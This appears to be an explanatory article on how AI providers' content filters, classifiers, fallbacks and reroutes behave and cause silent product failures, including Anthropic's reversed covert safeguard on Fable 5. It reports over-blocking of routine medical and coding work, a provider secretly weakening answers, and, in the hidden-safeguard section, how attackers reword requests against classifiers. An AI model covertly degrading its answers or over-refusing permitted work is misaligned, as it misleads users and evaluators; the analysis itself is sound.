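The signal that a filter has fired can differ among Microsoft's own interfaces. A developer on Microsoft's community forum described using the Responses API to run a research model on internal documents. The run worked for some time, then ended with the status "incomplete" and the content filter as the reason.

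### Filtering a stream with or without a buffer

By default, Microsoft collects streamed text in a buffer, checks it and releases it in chunks. Any customer can switch to Microsoft's Asynchronous Filter, which has no buffer and adds no delay. A user can therefore read a passage before the filter has checked it, and the filter can then block only the text that follows.

Buffering by a content filter can look like a fault. *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a stream that kept stalling after the first piece of text. After the developer switched the content filter to asynchronous mode, the model began responding at "lightning speed".

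Amazon Bedrock offers a similar choice for its guardrails. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (undated) says that the default synchronous mode delays the text until the scan is complete, but is more accurate. The better choice depends on the readers. A tool for adult novelists could reasonably put speed first, but a homework app for children should probably keep the delay, because a child could otherwise read a sentence before the app removes it.

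### OpenAI's delays and errors

OpenAI's GPT-5 checks can delay a streamed answer or stop it before any text appears. OpenAI's undated guidance doesn't specify an error code for a stopped answer but suggests that operators show a loading spinner during the delay.

Once OpenAI has blocked an end user's identifier, every later GPT-5 request with that identifier returns an "identifier blocked" error, regardless of what the request contains.

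In late November 2026, OpenAI returned the error code "cyber_policy" when it temporarily cut off access over suspicious cybersecurity activity. Customers with zero data retention could also get this code when OpenAI blocked a single request, even in the middle of a stream, so they couldn't tell from the code alone whether they had lost one answer or all access. If their next harmless request succeeded, the block had probably affected only one request.

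### Anthropic's fallback, step by step

Fallback is off by default on Anthropic's API. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues told customers that no account-wide switch existed, so the operator's software had to ask for fallback on every request. A request without the setting just returns the refusal. In November the feature was still in beta, and worked on Anthropic's own API and on the version of Google Cloud's Claude service that Anthropic manages. The process has four steps:

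1. The operator's software adds a "fallbacks" setting to the request, along with a header that switches on the beta feature. The setting is either the word "default" or a list of up to three models.
2. A classifier blocks the request. Only a classifier block starts a fallback. If the model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the operator gets the ordinary error.
3. The API chooses a substitute. With "default", the choice depends on the category of the block, and the refusal stands if Anthropic recommends no model for that category. With a list, the API tries each model in order.
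4. The substitute receives the same request, and the operator gets a single response that names the model that answered.

A model refusal doesn't start a fallback either, because no classifier was involved.

The "default" setting saves the operator from maintaining a list, but Anthropic doesn't publish which substitute it uses for each model, so the operator learns that only from the response. A named list gives more control, which matters to a company that has tested its product on particular models, but Anthropic limits the options. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit* (undated), requests to Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, while requests to Opus 5 can fall back only to Opus 4.8. The request must also be valid for every model on the list, or the API rejects it at the start.

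#### One response, annotated

Suppose a nursing student asks how botulinum toxin weakens muscles. The biology classifier on Fable 5 blocks the question, and Opus 5 answers it. A shortened response would look like this:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-5",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "fallback",
      "from": {"model": "claude-fable-5"},
      "to": {"model": "claude-opus-5"},
      "trigger": {"type": "refusal", "category": "bio"}
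    },
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "It stops nerve endings from releasing acetylcholine."
    }
  ],
  "stop_reason": "end_turn",
  "usage": {
    "iterations": [
      {"type": "message", "model": "claude-fable-5", "output_tokens": 0},
      {"type": "fallback_message", "model": "claude-opus-5", "output_tokens": 12}
    ]
  }
}
```

The "model" field at the top names the model that answered, not the one the operator requested. The first item in "content" is the fallback marker, which records that the request moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5 after a biology block. The second item is the text for the student, which is all she will see unless the operator's software reads the marker and notifies her of the switch.

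The stop reason is "end_turn", the same as for any finished answer, so software that checks only for "refusal" will not detect that a filter fired. The list under "iterations" records both attempts. Fable 5 produced no output, but the operator still pays for its input because the category is "bio". The operator also pays for Opus 5's answer.

#### Fallback in the middle of an answer

If the classifier acts partway through a streamed answer, the text already on the screen stays there. The marker appears at the break, and the substitute model continues from the partial text. The student could read a first paragraph by Fable 5 and a second by Opus 5. The start of the stream lists Fable 5 as the model, so the software has to get the substitute's name from the marker or from the usage record at the end.

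Without streaming, the API discards the partial text and the substitute answers from the beginning. The operator still pays for the discarded output.

Anthropic's guidance has been inconsistent about blocks that occur before any output in a stream. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues wrote that the retry was invisible in this case and produced no fallback event. Anthropic's main documentation from the same month put the fallback marker first in the response, and the November version does too. According to both sources, the usage record is a reliable sign of a fallback.

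#### Staying on the substitute

For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered, provided they include the fallback setting. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids paying for an attempt that the classifier would probably block again, since the blocked question is still in the history. The API identifies the conversation by a hash, a short code calculated from its earlier messages, and doesn't store the messages themselves for this purpose.

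The student may notice the effect on unrelated questions. If she asks about botulinum toxin and then, ten minutes later in the same conversation, asks for help planning her revision, Opus 5 will probably answer both. The second response has no fallback marker because no model declined that request. Only the usage record, together with the model name, shows that a substitute answered. If the conversation continues for another eight turns within the hour, software that counts markers would report one fallback, even though the substitute gave ten answers.

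In June 2026 sticky routing applied only to non-streamed responses, but by November it also covered streamed ones. Anthropic doesn't guarantee sticky routing, so the API may try the original model again at any time.

#### When the substitute is unavailable

If the substitute model has reached its rate limit or is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal without attempting the fallback. The response then includes a "recommended_model" field naming a model the operator's software can try directly. Anthropic calls this a hint rather than a guarantee.

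Each attempt counts against the rate limit of the model that runs it. If a product sends 1,000 requests a minute to Fable 5 and the classifiers block 5% of them, 50 requests a minute fall back to Opus 5. If the operator's limit for Opus 5 is 40 requests a minute, at least 10 of those 50 will come back as refusals. Sticky routing makes the shortage worse, because later turns in those conversations also count against the Opus 5 limit.

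In June 2026 the API also returned the refusal if a tool on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, had already run during the request.

#### Retrying from the operator's own software

Operators on other platforms can use Anthropic's software development kit, which retries blocked requests automatically, or write their own retry code. Claude Haiku 5.5 has no server-side fallback, so it requires one of these methods on every platform.

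Changing models partway through a long conversation can be expensive. Providers offer a prompt cache, which stores a processed copy of the earlier conversation so the model doesn't have to reprocess it for every message. Each model has its own cache, so the substitute model has to build a new one. In June 2026, writing to the cache cost at least 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading from it cost a tenth of the normal price. At Opus 5's price of $5 per million input tokens, a conversation of 100,000 tokens would cost about $0.63 to write and $0.05 to read.

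Anthropic refunds the difference through what it calls a fallback credit. If the blocked request had used the cache, the refusal can include a token, a string of characters that the operator's software sends back with the retry to claim the credit. The token expires after five minutes. The retry must repeat the system prompt, messages and tool definitions exactly, except that it may add the partial answer for the substitute model to continue. Server-side fallback and Anthropic's development kit apply the credit automatically. Refusals from Haiku 5.5 and from batches carry no credit, so the operator pays the full cost of building the new cache.

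## How does a filter decision become a silent failure in a product?

A filter decision becomes a silent failure when it changes what a product does and the operator doesn't recognise the filter as the cause. Ordinary monitoring tracks errors, response times and uptime, and a blocked request can look normal on all three.

The providers' documentation explains how most of these failures can arise. The evidence that they do arise comes mainly from developer forums, where one operator describes a problem and usually nobody confirms the cause. The forum cases below are anecdotes and can't show how common a failure is.

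### A block saved as an empty answer

Suppose a company uses Claude to summarise documents. Its program collects the text from each response and saves it:

```python
summary = "".join(b.text for b in response.content if b.type == "text")
save(document_id, summary)
```

When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request before any output, the API returns a success code and an empty content list. If the program converts that list to text and saves the result, it saves an empty string. The user then sees a blank page or, if the program fills blanks with a default, a message such as "Nothing to report".

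Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates does not detect refusals, and tianpan.co's *The finish reason your code never inspects* (2026) adds that the operator's success counter still goes up when a refusal occurs.

Developers can pick up this fault from sample code. In November 2026, Anthropic published a guide containing a short function that joins answers cut off by the length limit. The function requests more text while the stop reason is the length limit and otherwise returns what it has, so after a refusal it would return an empty string or a fragment. The guide also includes advice to check for refusals, but someone who copies only that function won't have the check.

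A filter decision can cause errors in other parts of a product. *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots* (Rehman, 2025) reports that filters on Azure bots occasionally blocked or altered customers' phone numbers, after which emails arrived without the conversation transcript and text messages went out with wrong or default values. Customers who receive such messages have no reason to suspect a content filter.

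Rehman's diagnosis may be wrong, however. Microsoft's detector for personal information was off by default that month and checked only the model's answers, but his complaint was about what users typed. A harm classifier may have wrongly flagged the numbers, or the fault may have been elsewhere. A moderator on Microsoft's external staff accepted his explanation and suggested a custom filter without asking to see an error code.

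Software between the operator and the provider can also hide the reason for a block. CX_PROGRAMMER_AND_DESIGNER, in *All Livekit Inference Gemini LLMs return "Completion_tokens=0" and stop responding*, reported that a voice product built on Gemini had started going silent after one or two turns, although the code hadn't changed since the day before. The logs showed only that the model had produced zero tokens. According to another user, LiveKit's service passes on token counts but not Gemini's finish reason or safety ratings, so the developer couldn't confirm that a filter was responsible. LiveKit's team tried but couldn't quite reproduce the fault.

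Even a monitoring tool may be misleading. In 2024, a user of Helicone, which logs calls to language models, reported that a couple of times the log had shown an ordinary answer with every harm category marked safe, when the user expected an error from Azure's filter. The cause is unclear from the thread.

A response can also be empty without a filter having blocked it. Claude sometimes returns an empty answer with the normal "end_turn" stop reason, typically after a tool result, because the model treats its turn as complete. An operator that counts every empty response as a block would overestimate how often the filter fires.

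### A data set with a hole in it

Blocks do more damage when they cluster in one subject. Suppose the company has 10,000 documents to summarise, and 300 of them are about toxicology. The filter blocks 90 of those 300 and 10 of the others.

| Subject | Documents | Refused | Remaining | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 300 | 90 | 210 | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Everything else | 9,700 | 10 | 9,690 | 97.0% | 97.9% |
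| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 100% | 100% |

The company has lost 1% of its documents overall, but 30% of those in toxicology and about 0.1% of those in all other subjects combined. An alarm set to go off at 2% overall would not go off, and someone reading a random sample of 50 summaries would probably see no blanks.

These numbers are invented, but the example uses toxicology because Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* listed it in October 2026 among the areas where Fable 5 and 5.1 block a large fraction of dual-use requests.

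The loss can also distort the findings within toxicology. Suppose 120 of the 300 documents report liver injury, so the true share is 40%. The filter reacts to detailed descriptions of poisoning, and it refuses 60 of those 120 documents and 30 of the other 180. If the company drops the refused documents, it finds liver injury in 60 of 210, or 29%. If its program saves each refusal as a blank and later treats blanks as "no injury reported", the company finds 60 in 300, or 20%. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because whether a record is missing depends on what it contains. Processing more documents won't correct the error, because the filter would keep removing the same kind of document.

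Companies often process large collections in batches. Anthropic's server-side fallback doesn't work for batch requests, so the operator has to collect the refused items and resubmit them to another model. If an item in a batch includes the fallback setting, it comes back as an error, which is at least easy to notice.

### Psychiatric notes on Azure

One operator has described a similar concentration of blocks in a medical product. On 17 November, Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, wrote that his company's transcription tool was working well for doctors, but that as the company extended it to psychologists and psychiatrists, Azure's self-harm filter blocked or redacted routine phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied" and "no self-injury intentions". He had already adjusted the filters and asked for an exception. Microsoft's support staff told him they had forwarded the request,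 but he saw no change.

This is one operator's account, and Müller doesn't give the threshold he was using for self-harm. A Microsoft moderator partly supported him in a reply, agreeing that the system can wrongly treat such phrases as unsafe. Under the definitions Microsoft published in June 2026, self-harm terms in a medical context count as "safe", so blocking them would be a false positive.

Müller noticed the blocks because they stopped his product from working at all. A partial failure would be more dangerous. If the filter removed only the line "suicidal thoughts denied", the next clinician couldn't distinguish the finished note from one by a psychiatrist who never asked about them. The company's overall failure rate might also stay low, because most of its customers would be doctors who seldom dictate such phrases.

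The replies offered two workarounds. The moderator suggested that clinicians review the raw transcript first and pass only redacted or approved passages to the language model. Redaction would avoid the filter, but it could leave the risk assessment out of the structured note. A volunteer suggested transcribing with Whisper, a speech model that Microsoft's content filters don't cover. This would at least preserve a complete transcript that someone could check the note against.

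### A cut-off answer treated as complete

A filter that stops an answer partway leaves partial text, which the software may present as the whole answer. Anthropic's API sends the stop reason in a separate event after the text. A program that displays text as it arrives and closes when the stream ends can work well in testing without ever reading that event.

A truncated response is easiest to detect when the operator expects structured data. As tianpan.co points out, a program that receives half a JSON record will fail to parse it and raise an error, but a program that receives half a paragraph of prose will not. The operator's logs may therefore include the harmless parsing failures but not the truncated prose that reaches customers.

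Readers are much less likely to notice that an answer has been cut off if it ends with a complete sentence than if it breaks off partway through one. Suppose a pharmacy's assistant is listing five drugs that interact with a patient's prescription, and the filter cuts the stream after the third. The reader sees a list of three drugs, with no sign that two are missing. A quality check that looks for false statements would also pass the answer, because every sentence in it is correct.

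Microsoft's API can produce the same result without streaming, because it occasionally returns part of a long blocked answer. Code written on the assumption that blocked answers are empty, as they usually are, would treat the partial answer as a success.

### A refused turn that blocks the rest of the conversation

Language models don't retain messages between requests, so the operator's software sends the whole conversation each time. This includes any message that triggered one of Anthropic's classifiers, and the refusals continue until the software removes or rephrases that message.

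A nursing student might ask about a nerve toxin, get an apology instead of an answer, and then ask for help with a revision timetable. That request also fails, as does every later one until she starts a new conversation. If she closes the window instead, she appears in the operator's records as a user who lost interest.

Counting refusals doesn't necessarily reveal their cause. Suppose 10 conversations each run to twelve messages, and the classifier blocks the third message in each and every message after it. The log then contains 100 refusals, 90 of them for messages that would have passed on their own. If the operator's dashboard shows only the latest message for each refusal, staff will mostly see requests such as "make me a timetable" and may conclude that the classifier fires at random.

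Microsoft's four harm filters are less prone to this failure on the input side because they check only the latest user message in a chat. With Anthropic's Fable models, the trigger might even carry over into a new conversation, because the checks also cover memory, the notes that the product saves between conversations. If one of those notes contains the offending text, the new conversation could fail from its first message.

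### An agent stopped by something it read

Agents read far more text than their users type, including files and search results, and Anthropic's checks cover that text too. A check can therefore flag a request even when the user's instruction is innocent, and staff who investigate the failure by reading only the user's prompt won't find the cause.

A low block rate per document can become a high failure rate per task. Suppose an agent reads 40 files for each task, and each file has a 0.5% chance of triggering a block. If blocks occur independently, about 18% of tasks (1 − 0.995⁴⁰) will run into at least one.

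In July 2025, a user of the Cursor code editor reported a case of this kind in *Gemini 2.5 Pro errors out*. The agent was working on a simple data file in a project that analysed a financial order book. It stopped with a message that the provider had refused the request "based on the content", but the message didn't identify that content. The error was intermittent, and other models handled the file. The opening report doesn't establish that the file was the trigger.

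Many agents have instructions to skip any file they can't process, so that one damaged file doesn't ruin an overnight job. Such an agent would also skip a file that the filter blocks and finish its report without it, so the omission could go unnoticed. The rule also gives outsiders some influence over the report, because anyone who can add text to a page the agent reads might be able to trigger the filter and keep that page out.

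### A sub-agent's refusal lost inside a longer task

An agent often hands parts of a longer job to sub-agents, which are separate model calls with their own instructions. Suppose a company asks for a report on a pesticide, and the main agent assigns five sub-agents to cover its sales, regulation, crop yields, alternatives and toxicity. The classifier blocks the toxicity sub-agent, which returns an empty result. The main agent then writes a fluent report on the other four subjects, or fills in the toxicity section from its general knowledge. Either way, the main agent's stop reason is "end_turn", and the company's software records a completed task.

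An operator that uses fallback can still be exposed to this. Anthropic warns that the fallback setting on the main request doesn't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so each sub-agent needs its own. Code that retries failed requests also needs to include the setting, or the operator loses protection on the requests most likely to need it. Anthropic also advises against controlling fallback through a shared switch, because the switch can stop matching the requests it is meant to cover.

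Moving to another platform can remove the protection too. UK AISI's Inspect software ignores its fallback setting on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Azure, and in batch mode. It gives a warning, but a team that runs hundreds of jobs overnight may well not read it.

A program can also miss a refusal if it checks only whether a task "succeeded". In Anthropic's development kit for agents, both successful and failed results carry a stop reason, which the program has to read separately to detect that the model declined.

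### A weaker model answering without the product saying so

Fallback avoids most of the failures above because the user still gets an answer, but it creates another if the product doesn't show that the model changed. In October 2026, Anthropic's own apps displayed a notice when a conversation moved from Fable to an Opus model, and labelled the answer with the model's name. A business using the API has to build that notice itself.

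A weaker model might instead process the 90 toxicology documents, out of 300, that the filter refused. If Fable 5 extracts the right facts from 95% of documents and the substitute from 80%, accuracy on toxicology is (210 × 0.95 + 90 × 0.80) / 300, or 90.5%. Across all 10,000 documents, accuracy falls only from 95% to about 94.9%. The toxicology summaries are still worse than the others, but the company no longer has any blanks to alert it.

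Some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, experienced such a switch in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explained that automated monitors looked for suspicious cyber activity and rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. Only the latest test version of the command-line tool showed a notice then, but OpenAI expected to add it to the other versions within days.

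*Ask HN (2026)* describes how one customer discovered a model switch. On 12 February, the tool worked normally from the morning, then became much slower and had a "very different feeling". The user turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named as the model. A follow-up comment reported that the problem had returned even after identity verification. The log excerpt is fairly good evidence of the switch, and OpenAI had described the mechanism, but the log doesn't show what triggered the switch for this user.

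OpenAI said it expected rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic. The people affected weren't necessarily doing security work. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety (2026)* lists complaints from developers who received cyber warnings while redesigning a user interface, entering a machine-learning competition, or building a video-download tool that used their own browser cookies. These are complaints to the vendor, so they don't measure how often this happens.

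OpenAI recorded the model's name where a determined customer could find it. A provider can also deliberately weaken an answer without any such signal, as Anthropic did for a time with questions about building AI models.

### Extra checks that slow every request

Risky requests can slow down an account's other requests. In June 2026, OpenAI said that a high volume of recent cyber or biology requests that its systems judged potentially risky could lead to additional checks on every request to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including those on other subjects. The checks were temporary, but OpenAI gave no fixed duration because new risky activity could extend them.

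Suppose a legal-research service uses OpenAI's API, and one of its customers, a law firm that files vaccine patents, asks questions that trigger the additional checks. If each check takes three seconds, an answer that normally arrives in four seconds takes seven for all the service's users, including divorce lawyers. Codex shows a message explaining the wait, but the API returns the answer late without an explanation.

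Monitoring would show the slowdown, but the service's engineers would probably wrongly suspect the network or a general problem at OpenAI, because no requests fail and the delay affects every customer and subject. Their usual remedies could make matters worse. Software that retries after six seconds would abandon requests that would have succeeded, and the repeated patent questions might count as new risky activity and prolong the checks.

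By 31 July, the same help article no longer explained account-wide checks. OpenAI said only that an additional check could make a response take longer than usual. The company may have stopped checking whole accounts, or it may just have shortened the article. An engineer who reads the later version has less reason to connect an afternoon of slow responses with one customer's vaccine patents.

### A retrained filter behind an unchanged model name

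A provider can retrain a classifier without changing the name of the model it guards. The operator's code, prompts, model name and saved launch test results all stay the same. If the product then behaves differently, the operator won't find the cause in its own change records.

Fable 5, for example, got a stricter cyber classifier in July 2026 and a narrower biology classifier in August. The biology update reached Anthropic's own platform on 6 August and was due to reach Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry later. For a time, the same biology question to the same model could be allowed on one platform and blocked on another. An operator that tested on Anthropic's API but served customers through Bedrock would have tested a different filter from the one applied to its customers' requests.

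A company can also misread the cause of an improvement. If it rewrote its system prompt in the first week of August and saw its biology refusals drop, it might well credit the new prompt.

Users of Google's AI Studio, a site for trying out Gemini, have complained about a change in how blocks appear. In *New Censorship in Google AI Studio*, one wrote that answers used to stop halfway, but that the site now generated a full answer and then removed all of it. In a similar thread, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, someone apparently on Google's staff replied that they hadn't seen such a change and asked for a recording. These reports are unconfirmed and concern the site rather than the API.

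#### Changes that look like a filter

Operators sometimes blame a filter when the model itself has changed. In May 2025, Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane, found that his app for survivors of sexual violence stopped working properly after Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* reported that the update seemed to have made the safety settings unusable. In Darcy's account, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, the model refused to engage, or produced empty boilerplate, even with every filter disabled.

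Replies such as "I can't help with that" suggest that the model itself was declining, since a Gemini filter clears the text instead of writing an apology. The change was still silent, because according to a reply in that thread, Google had redirected an older model name, "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25", to the new model without warning. A developer who had chosen the dated version to keep behaviour stable would have received the new behaviour anyway.

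Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, may have made a similar mistake. His product, which helps people book medical appointments and look for jobs, kept receiving "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", although he had set the violence and self-harm filters to block only high-severity content. He called the replies false positives and asked Microsoft to investigate. But a block by Microsoft's filter normally produces an error or a "content_filter" finish reason, so an apology in ordinary text more likely came from the model, in which case no filter setting would have fixed it.

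### When the filter does not run

The opposite failure is a filter that doesn't check the text. A safeguard "fails open" if it lets everything through when it breaks, and "fails closed" if it blocks everything. In April 2026, Microsoft's content filter failed open when it was down or too slow.

When the filter does not check an answer, the API still returns it as a normal success. The only sign is the "content_filter_error" code in the filter results, which Microsoft advises operators to check for.

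Ordinary code can easily miss this error. Suppose a program checks whether "filtered" is true in the violence result. When the filter fails, that result is missing, and many programs treat a missing value as false. The program then proceeds as if the filter had found nothing to block. The operator's count of blocked answers also falls during the outage, which looks like an improvement.

The software must also receive the filter results. According to Microsoft in March 2026, the API versions that return them in all scenarios are the 2024-02-01 general release and preview versions from 2023-06-01 onwards. An operator using an older version should check whether it would see the error.

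Suppose the filter is down for 20 minutes, and the product generates 3,000 answers an hour. Readers receive 1,000 unchecked answers. If the filter normally blocks one answer in 500, it would have blocked about two of them. For a tool that drafts marketing copy, that is probably better than 20 minutes without service. The developer of a homework app for children might prefer to show nothing, but that is possible only if the app's software reads the error and holds back the answer.

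The case for failing closed is stronger when a filter checks an agent's actions rather than its text, because an unchecked command might do more harm than an insult, for example by deleting a customer's database. OpenAI tells operators whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each proposed tool call and to "fail closed when review is unavailable".

A filter can also be missing because part of the operator's software doesn't request it. On Amazon Bedrock, the main program may include the guardrail's ID in every call while a retry routine omits it. Unless the operator's organisation enforces a guardrail, the retries run without one and produce no filter error, because Bedrock treats a call without a guardrail as valid.

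## Do providers tell customers when a safeguard has changed an answer?

Providers usually tell customers, though often only in a field that the operator's software has to read. The clearest known exception is a safeguard that Anthropic put on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which weakened some answers without notifying the operator or the end user. Researchers objected, and within about two days Anthropic had replaced it with a visible safeguard.

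### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, which reports the model's test results and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the card about requests for help with "frontier LLM development". Anthropic's examples of this work were building the software for a model's main training run, linking many machines to train one model, and designing chips for machine learning.

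On other restricted subjects, such as biology, Fable 5 visibly handed the request to a weaker model. On frontier development it would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without showing the user that it had done so. The passage gave three examples of how:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives. The provider might add an instruction to keep the advice general, for instance.
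- **A steering vector** is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's activations as it writes, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. A linear probe only reads the activations, whereas a steering vector changes them.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest of the model alone. The provider can then apply those weights to selected requests.

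Anthropic had already described adding instructions to prompts to counter spam and malware. Those instructions were meant to prevent harmful answers, while the Fable 5 safeguard was meant to make the model less helpful with lawful engineering work.

Fable 5 itself wrote the weakened answer, so the response would presumably have named Fable 5 as the model, ended normally and been billed at full price. Software that checked for refusals, empty text or a change of model would not have detected the weakening.

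Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those figures imply a large effect on a few customers. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, and 0.1% of them received all the weakened answers, about 30% of those organisations' requests (0.03 / 0.1) would have been affected. If those organisations each sent ten times the average, the share would have been 3%.

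Customers could easily have missed the passage. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a LessWrong post from the day after the release, points out that Anthropic's launch announcement did not mention this safeguard. In the announcement, Anthropic listed three areas that the classifiers covered and promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred. This was accurate for those three areas, but a customer who read only the announcement would reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 had no hidden safeguards.

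Early prototypes also caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, according to the revised system card. Anthropic discusses these failures as a question of the model's welfare and says the launched version caused no increase in apparent distress, but it gives no rate of reasoning failures for that version. The prototypes show that a method designed to make answers slightly less useful can also damage them in ways the provider didn't intend.

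### The reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the objections began within hours and came from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as from its regular critics. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the policy would also hold back people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

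Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and had revised the system card by 11 June. Flagged requests would now fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice in Anthropic's own apps, and the API would return a reason for the refusal.

The revised section on the safeguard no longer mentions the three methods or the 0.03% estimate. A changelog records that the safeguard changed, and a later section describes the original only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Readers of the current card can therefore learn that an earlier version existed, but not how it worked.

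The reversal changed the notice to users but left the restriction in place. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals, and *Behold Mythos!* objected to giving possible competitors weaker help, even when users are notified.

### Does hiding a safeguard make it more precise?

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement on why it first chose an invisible safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which Anthropic said let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

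The argument depends on how people attack filters. An attacker who sees that a filter has blocked a request rewords it and tries again. The LessWrong post cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a UK AISI method that improves its prompts using only whether a classifier flagged them. To resist such attacks, a provider has to block requests that only resemble forbidden ones, which stops more harmless work. If attackers can't tell when the safeguard has acted, they don't know which rewording succeeded, and the provider can let borderline requests through.

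Weakening an answer without telling the customer makes it harder for an attacker to learn whether a request triggered the safeguard. Suppose that code from Fable 5 passes an attacker's test 80% of the time at full strength and 60% of the time when weakened. With a visible block, the attacker learns the outcome from one request. To tell 80% from 60% with a 5% chance of error either way, the attacker would have to run each request about 54 times. That is a serious obstacle for someone trying thousands of rewordings, but a large AI company could easily afford it for a few important requests.

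A smaller reduction is harder to detect. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 75% one would take about 750 runs per request. However, a safeguard that lowers a competitor's success rate by only that much withholds little. When attackers can test the answers, a provider probably can't have a safeguard that is both very hard to notice and makes a large difference.

Anthropic's argument works better for open-ended research, where no quick test exists. One commenter on the LessWrong post argues that people who have never seen the model's full-strength work on AI research have nothing to compare a weakened answer with. Another expects a determined state-backed group to recognise the pattern within hours. Neither offers evidence, and whether users can detect a weakened answer probably depends on the task.

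The post's author also asks why, if hiding a safeguard makes it more robust, Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity safeguards, where more seems to be at stake. Anthropic's statement suggests it chose secrecy mainly to save time. That might justify a short delay before adding a notice, but it is a weak reason never to add one.

Later evidence suggests that a visible safeguard can become reasonably precise. In June, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives, and one commenter reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. By September, Anthropic listed the competing-model category among those where it measured low volumes of false positives. It published no figures, and it may not count harmless requests it blocks on purpose as false positives. But if the claim is broadly right, the visible version took about three months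 to reach the precision Anthropic had wanted from the hidden version.

Anthropic could also have chosen something between an immediate notice and none at all, such as telling each organisation at the end of the month how many of its answers the safeguard had changed. A monthly total would give little help to an attacker testing rewordings, but it would at least let honest customers know they had reason to complain.

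### What a weakened answer costs the customer

An engineer who asks why her training run keeps crashing and gets a deliberately vague answer may spend two days following it, whereas she could have tried another model immediately if her request had been blocked. She also can't appeal the decision to weaken the answer, because she doesn't know about it.

Anthropic's average figure wouldn't help a customer decide whether to suspect the safeguard of causing a poor answer. Suppose that 10% of ordinary answers are poor and that every weakened answer is poor. If 0.03% of her answers were weakened, the safeguard would account for only about 0.3% of the poor ones. If 30% were weakened, it would account for about 81% (30 / (30 + 7)). Only Anthropic could find out which case applies to her.

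Hiding the safeguard also makes it harder to correct. The LessWrong post argues that users' complaints about earlier filters helped Anthropic make them more precise, and that users can't report false positives they haven't noticed. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives would have rested entirely on its own checks. The safeguard could also have spread to more subjects while customers saw only a general decline in quality.

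The safeguard also gave people it hadn't affected reason to worry. The author reports that almost none of the safety researchers they spoke to could tell whether their work would trigger it, which made the researchers very hesitant to use Fable 5. These were one person's friends in the first 24 hours, so their reaction may not be typical. Still, the 0.03% estimate doesn't capture the effect on customers near the boundary, who all have to allow for the possibility of triggering the safeguard.

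#### Corrupted evaluations

A hidden safeguard also distorts measurements of the model. Suppose Fable 5 would solve 80% of the tasks in a test of AI engineering, but the safeguard lowers its success rate to 50% on 30% of them. The model would score 71% overall, and the tester would publish that figure as its ability.

Visible fallbacks avoid this problem. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding work in a command line, Anthropic reported 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88% for Mythos 5. It added that Opus 4.8 had taken over the rest of the task after a safety refusal in 20.9% of Fable 5's runs. Readers can account for this when comparing the two scores.

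At 0.03% of traffic, the hidden safeguard would probably not have changed most general benchmark scores. It would have mattered most in tests of whether models can speed up AI development, which are among the most important to safety researchers. Some of those researchers also study whether a model might secretly underperform, and a hidden safeguard would produce the same signs.

#### The provider's own interest

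In its revised card, Anthropic says it restricted this work because it is concerned about speeding up other developers who build similarly risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it remains uncertain how severe that risk is. It also argues that its terms of service do little to stop the people most willing to break them. Both are reasonable arguments for a technical filter.

Those arguments are weaker for this particular filter. It responds to the subject of a request, so it treats careful and reckless developers alike. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for others. The revised card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, said the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use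 safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

A provider that gains commercially from a broad filter has less incentive to correct the filter's mistakes, so customers have more reason to check where it applies. The hidden version of the filter made those checks nearly impossible. The commercial interest doesn't prove that the safety concern was insincere.

### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI's switch of some Codex users to an older model in February 2026 looks similar at first.

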